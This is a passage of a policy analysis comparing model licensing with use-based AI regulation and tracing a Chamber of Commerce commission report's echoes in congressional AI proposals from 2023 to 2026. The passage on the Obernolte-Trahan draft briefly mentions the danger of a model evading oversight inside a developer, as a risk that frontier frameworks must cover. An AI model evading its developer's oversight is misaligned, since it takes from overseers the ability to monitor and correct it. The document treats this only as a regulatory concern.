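
The difference between licensing models and regulating uses is easiest to see with a general-purpose chatbot. Suppose a company has trained a powerful one and plans to offer it to the public. One customer will ask it to recommend a restaurant, another will use it to rank job applicants, and a third will ask how to make a virus more contagious.

Under Altman's proposal, a company would need a license before releasing a model that exceeded the threshold for computing power or dangerous capabilities. Testers would check whether the model could substantially help someone design a biological weapon, and outside auditors would review the results. A failure could stop the release, regardless of the chatbot's stated purpose.

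The license would protect the job applicants much less. A model can pass every test for biological danger and still rank women below equally qualified men. An employer could also use a smaller model that needs no license. Altman acknowledged that smaller models can cause great harm, but his plan left the rules for them largely undecided.

Under Montgomery's proposal, regulators would start with what customers use the AI for. Recommending a restaurant is one of her examples of a low-risk use, so it would face few rules beyond telling people that they are talking to an AI. Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use, so the employer, or the firm that built the hiring tool, would have to assess the tool's impact and test it for bias. The Commission's approach would lead to similar duties if a risk assessment found a high risk.

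This scheme has more difficulty with the customer asking about the virus. The company has not marketed the chatbot for biology, and no business has deployed it for that purpose. The customer may be breaking the law, but the authorities might learn of it only after the damage is done. Hirono raised this general difficulty with Montgomery at the hearing. She said the same tool can write a joke or produce material for election fraud, so the government would probably need to look at more than its uses.

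A defender of use-based regulation could reply that offering a chatbot to the public is a use, and that Congress could classify it as high-risk. This would close much of the gap, but the company would then have to test everything the model might do for anyone, which is close to regulating the model itself. The wrench analogy fails because a wrench does not acquire new abilities that its maker has to discover by testing.

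Congress could adopt both schemes, since licensing developers does not prevent separate rules for employers. Altman told Ossoff that the law should limit both what a deployed model can do and what it actually does. Marcus's plan would add a third test, the number of people a product reaches. A fairly weak chatbot with 100 million users might need no license from Altman's agency but would still face Marcus's safety review.

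### Which approach the press reported

Altman's call for an agency dominated the coverage. The Associated Press (2023) story put a US or global regulator in its headline and mentioned Montgomery's alternative, precision regulation, near the end. The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* did the same. Fortune (2023) and SecurityWeek also contrasted precision regulation with Altman's proposal. These four accounts share several sentences almost word for word, so they are better evidence of how widely one version of the story spread than of four separate editorial judgments.

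Deccan Herald likewise focused on Altman and the licensing agency he proposed. Nextgov's *AI Industry Leaders Encourage 'Critical' Congressional Regulation of Emerging Tech* (2023) covered Montgomery's disagreement about the agency, but overstated her answer to Graham by reporting that she thought new AI tools should broadly require licenses.

Other outlets gave IBM more prominence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, IBM Ask Senate to Act on AI After Past Tech Failures* (2023) led with the two companies' shared request for regulation. The Washington Examiner's *IBM executive to ask Congress for ‘precision regulation’ of artificial intelligence* focused on Montgomery's proposal, but it appeared before the hearing and relied on her prepared remarks.

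Altman's emphasis had changed when he returned to the Senate in May 2025. He urged the country to keep doing what had worked and "not make a silly mistake." Fortune (2025) described his testimony as "worlds away" from his 2023 appearance.

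## Traces of the report's ideas in Congress, 2023 to 2026

Between May 2023 and December 2026, members of Congress proposed several ways to regulate AI, most of which partly overlap with the Commission's report. Overlap alone is poor evidence of influence, because a legislator could have put together most of the Commission's scheme from other sources. The EU's draft AI Act already sorted uses by risk, the NIST AI RMF already supplied a vocabulary for managing risk, and IBM had argued for use-based regulation since 2020.

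Three grades of evidence help to separate influence from coincidence:

- Citation: a proposal or its sponsors cite the Commission's report.
- Lobbying: the Chamber used the report to argue for or against the proposal.
- Resemblance: the ideas match but could equally have come from elsewhere.

No proposal is known to cite the report. Bills rarely cite outside reports, so the lack of citations is weaker evidence against influence than it would be in a scholarly article. The only proposal linked to the report by lobbying is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans intimate deepfakes.

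| Proposal | Main idea | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, September 2023 | License advanced models | Resemblance on disclosure; opposed on licensing |
| Thune-Klobuchar bill, November 2023 | Duties that rise with risk | Resemblance |
| Senate working group's roadmap, May 2024 | Look for gaps in existing law | Resemblance |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2024–2025 | Ban intimate deepfakes | Lobbying |
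| House task force report, December 2024 | Rely on sector regulators | Resemblance |
| Moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | Stop states enforcing AI rules | Resemblance; the Chamber lobbied without citing the report |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Preempt some state laws and regulate frontier developers | Resemblance on the patchwork; opposed on frontier models |
| SAFE AI, MONITOR and revised FRONTIER bills, late 2026 | Federal oversight of frontier models | None for their main provisions |

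### Licensing and risk tiers in the Senate

Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework in September 2023, four months after their hearing with Altman. They wanted an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep a license, a company would have to test its models before release, manage their risks and report harmful incidents. People harmed by AI would also be able to sue.

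The Commission had not recommended licensing, a new regulator or a new right to sue. Its report and the framework both state that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, but the White House had already asked for that in its Blueprint. Quaadman sent the report to both senators before the hearing, but if they read it, they rejected its advice on the main question.

It is unclear whether the Chamber publicly opposed the framework. In September 2026, the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

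In November 2023, John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, which is much closer to the Commission's scheme. The bill had two main tiers. "High-impact" systems would make decisions about people's access to things like housing, jobs, credit, education or health care, and the companies deploying them would send transparency reports to the Commerce Department. "Critical-impact" systems would include some used in criminal justice, critical infrastructure and biometric identification. Companies would have to assess the risks of these systems and certify that the systems met federal testing standards.

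The bill's list of high-impact areas is nearly the same as the Commission's list of sensitive areas. The bill covered a system in one of these areas only if it posed a significant risk to constitutional rights or safety, which would have addressed much of the Commission's objection to broad categories. Like the Commission, the sponsors distinguished developers from deployers and relied on companies to check themselves.

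Other sources explain the bill at least as well as the Chamber's report does. The critical-impact tier looks more like the EU's draft, which also singled out biometrics, infrastructure and law enforcement. The sponsors wanted the risk assessments to describe how a company maps, measures and manages risk, and those are three of the four functions in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

The Chamber missed a good opportunity to connect the report with this bill. On 30 July 2024, the day before the Senate Commerce Committee considered the bill, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote to the committee's leaders, Maria Cantwell and Ted Cruz. It quoted the Commission and repeated its advice that new AI laws be risk-based and technology-neutral. It endorsed three other bills by name, two of them about broadband and transport workers, but did not mention Thune and Klobuchar's. The committee approved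 an amended version of their bill the next day, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), but the bill never became law.

The Chamber may have disliked the bill or been waiting for the amended text. Either way, its silence makes it hard to treat the closest match in Congress as a result of the Commission's work.

### Existing law first

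In the same letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote that the Senate's bipartisan AI working group "supported this same approach" as the Commission. That approach was to check existing law before writing new law, which the Commission had called a "level-setting exercise" that would reveal where agencies needed clearer or additional rules. The working group's members, Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, had held nine forums and then published a roadmap for AI legislation in May 2024.

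The comparison is fair. The senators asked committees to look for gaps in how existing laws apply to AI and to draft legislation where necessary. They also worried, as the Commission had, that an opaque system might make it impossible to tell whether a company was obeying the law. But legislators ordinarily check existing law first, and the Chamber claimed only that the senators agreed with the Commission, not that they had learned from it. The roadmap also went well beyond the report in places, calling for at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI innovation and asking committees to consider when developers should have to test powerful models before release.

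The Chamber told the committee to take into account *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the June 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended courts' deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so that agencies would "not rely on ambiguous authorities" when they regulated AI. The Commission had not made this qualification, and it weakens the Commission's first pillar. Most of the statutes that the Commission wanted agencies to enforce were written before modern AI, so it is often unclear how they apply to it. If agencies must avoid ambiguous cases, relying on existing law will produce less regulation than the Commission's report suggests.

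The letter's most concrete request was for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a bill by Cruz and Klobuchar against sharing intimate images without consent, including AI fakes. The Chamber cited the Commission's page on deepfakes in support, writing that the Commission had seen a need for "more immediate legislation" in this area. That is a little stronger than the original, which only suggested extending state revenge-porn laws to cover deepfakes.

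Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in April 2025, and President Trump signed it in May. The law makes it a federal crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images, real or fabricated, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It applies the Commission's remedy at the federal level and adds the removal requirement, which the Commission had not discussed.

This is the best-documented use of the report to support a bill that became law, but the two-year-old report probably contributed little, because the bill had ample support without it. Teenage victims and their families campaigned for the bill, Melania Trump promoted it, and only two members of the House voted against it.

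### The House task force

House leaders created a bipartisan AI task force in 2024, with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, as chair and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as co-chair. Route Fifty's *House AI Task Force recommends sector-specific regs in final report* (2024) describes regulation by sector and an incremental approach as two key ideas in the task force's final report, released that December. The first principle listed in Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence* is "Identify AI Issue Novelty," which means asking whether AI has created a new problem or one that existing law already covers.

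The task force looked to existing "sector-specific regulators," as quoted in Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*. It also thought it unreasonable to expect Congress to finish legislating on AI that year. These positions are close to the Commission's first, second and fourth pillars. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024), Jordan Crenshaw of C_TEC said the findings "closely align" with the Chamber's call for a sector-specific, risk-based approach.

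The Commission's report may have influenced the task force's report through the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte was a member. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) submitted the Commission's report to that committee in December 2023 for a hearing on using agencies' expertise to promote American leadership in AI. But Obernolte also had a graduate degree in AI and his own views on how to regulate it, and American agencies were already organized by sector. Crenshaw's praise came after the task force had finished, so it is evidence that the Chamber liked the result, but not that the Chamber caused it.

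By then the Chamber was citing the Commission's report less consistently. In September 2024 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked the House Science Committee to approve two AI bills. One would establish a national research resource to give more researchers access to AI tools, and the other would have NIST help small businesses use AI. The Commission had recommended wider access to data for researchers and small firms, and had praised NIST at length. The Chamber cited an earlier letter on its AI priorities, its own small-business survey and a Goldman Sachs forecast, but not the Commission's report.

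### From patchwork to preemption

The Commission had complained about a patchwork of state laws but had not asked Congress to override them. The Chamber asked for this in 2025, after House Republicans put a 10-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI rules into a large budget bill. In June, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and many state and local chambers sent a letter supporting the moratorium to Thune, by then the Senate majority leader, and Schumer.

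The signatories mainly argued that state laws affect people in other states. Companies want to sell one product nationwide, so they build it to satisfy the strictest rules, and customers in a state with no AI law get the restricted version too. The signatories counted more than 1,000 state and local AI bills that year. They did not cite the Commission, but they did cite a Chamber survey in which a quarter of small-business owners said that legal or compliance worries kept them from using AI.

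The moratorium would have given Congress time to adopt tailored rules "as necessary," in the signatories' words, but would not have required it to adopt any. A decade without state enforcement or federal rules would have been hard to reconcile with the commission's warning against a failure to regulate. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill.

Adam Thierer, a former member of the Commission, is more directly connected to this proposal than the report is. In 2024 he called for a "learning period" during which Congress would hold off new AI-specific regulation, including by the states. He defended a moratorium before a House subcommittee in May 2025. He argued for the pause with the same comparison to the early internet that the Commission had made. The Commission had not recommended a moratorium, so this is evidence of Thierer's influence rather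 than the report's.

The moratorium is also somewhat at odds with his praise of the report, written for the R Street Institute, in which he called for a "nimble and flexible approach" to a technology that changes almost daily. The moratorium would stop states from responding for ten years. A defender could answer that it would bind only the states and that Congress could end it at any time.

Two attempts in Congress to preempt state AI laws had failed by April 2026, according to *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), written for the Institute for Family Studies. The White House nevertheless released a framework that March calling for "minimally burdensome" federal rules in place of state ones. The framework also used the patchwork argument, which was common by then and need not have come from the Chamber.

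In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a compromise called the Great American AI Act. The 269-page discussion draft would have preempted for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized," and that state attorneys general would help enforce the federal version.

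The draft would therefore have left much of the patchwork the Commission described in place. New York City's law on hiring tools, for example, would probably have survived because it applies to employers who use the tools, not to companies that train models. The draft would also have reversed the Commission's preference for regulating uses, because the federal government would have regulated model development while the states kept their power over uses.

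In return for preemption, the sponsors proposed new duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each would have to publish a framework explaining how it identifies and manages catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The framework would also have to cover the security of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and the danger of a model evading oversight inside the company. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

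The bargain drew criticism from several sides. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but harmful on balance because of its preemption clause. Industry and labor groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The Chamber's position is unclear.

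The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identifies another provision, a requirement to disclose mass layoffs related to AI, that has a parallel in the Commission's report. The Commission had asked for better data on how AI affects workers, but many economists and unions had too, so this match is also weak evidence of influence.

### Frontier models move to the center

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part of their draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, with four cosponsors from both parties. The bill would have required large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online essay about the bill, praised the seven weeks between draft and bill as fast for Congress. But Saxena (2026), in *11 AI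 Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

By then, legislators had found an alternative to the licensing Altman had proposed in 2023. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that frontier developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Companies wrote such frameworks voluntarily before states began to require them. The Commission had recommended much the same sequence, with industry standards informing later legislation, but it had in mind uses such as hiring and lending.

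In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded that summer, named one of the commissioners, Chris Meserole, its first executive director. The forum develops safety practices for frontier models, while the Commission barely discussed these models. Meserole may have brought the Commission's preference for industry standards with him, but the forum's founders had chosen that approach before they hired him. His appointment does not show that the report shaped the frontier bills.

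Pressure for binding rules grew after a series of incidents involving AI agents in the summer of 2026. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to Thune and Schumer, the two leaders the Chamber had lobbied for the moratorium. The groups asked for mandatory safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and federal minimum requirements that states could exceed.

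Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI by 4 December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills would rely on independent organizations to check the models.

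The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. This discussion draft by the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A federal center for AI standards could limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem.

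All three depart from the Commission's principle that laws should address applications and not the technology, because they would regulate a model for what it can do before anyone has chosen a use for it. They also rely on outside evaluation, which the Commission refused to make mandatory in 2023 because auditing standards were lacking. If those standards now exist, a commissioner could consistently support mandatory audits in 2026. Schiff's licensing scheme would be harder to reconcile with the report.

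None of the three is law, and the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Any bill not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the new Congress, which may improve the prospects of the stronger bills, although Trump could still veto them. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has separately given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

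### The Chamber's arguments in October 2026

The Chamber still makes many of the Commission's arguments, though it no longer always cites the Commission. In October 2026, Jeff Tomkowitz of C_TEC submitted testimony to the New York City Council on a package of AI bills. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (2026), he asked for risk-based rules with precise definitions and warned that broad definitions could cover routine business software. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce report similarly criticizes the EU's draft definition of AI, which C_TEC thought could arguably include a simple digital wristwatch.

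Tomkowitz also wanted the council to recognize existing rules in heavily regulated industries and to avoid conflicts with state and federal law. He opposed new private rights to sue. When the council considered requiring third parties to validate AI systems before sale or use, he objected that this could become "pre-deployment approval." He preferred risk assessments and documentation, as the Commission had, but acknowledged that third parties can play a valuable role. He also wanted clear standards in place before enforcement began, as the Commission had for audits.

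The language about frontier systems is new. Tomkowitz argued that ordinary software does not "pose the same risks as frontier or high-impact AI systems." He still asked the council to regulate "clearly defined high-risk uses," so he accepted that some models are more dangerous than others, but not that the law should regulate them as models.

He also pointed to New York State's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers, as a reason for the council to ask whether it needed its own bills. The moratorium the Chamber supported in 2025 would probably have prevented the state from enforcing that law.
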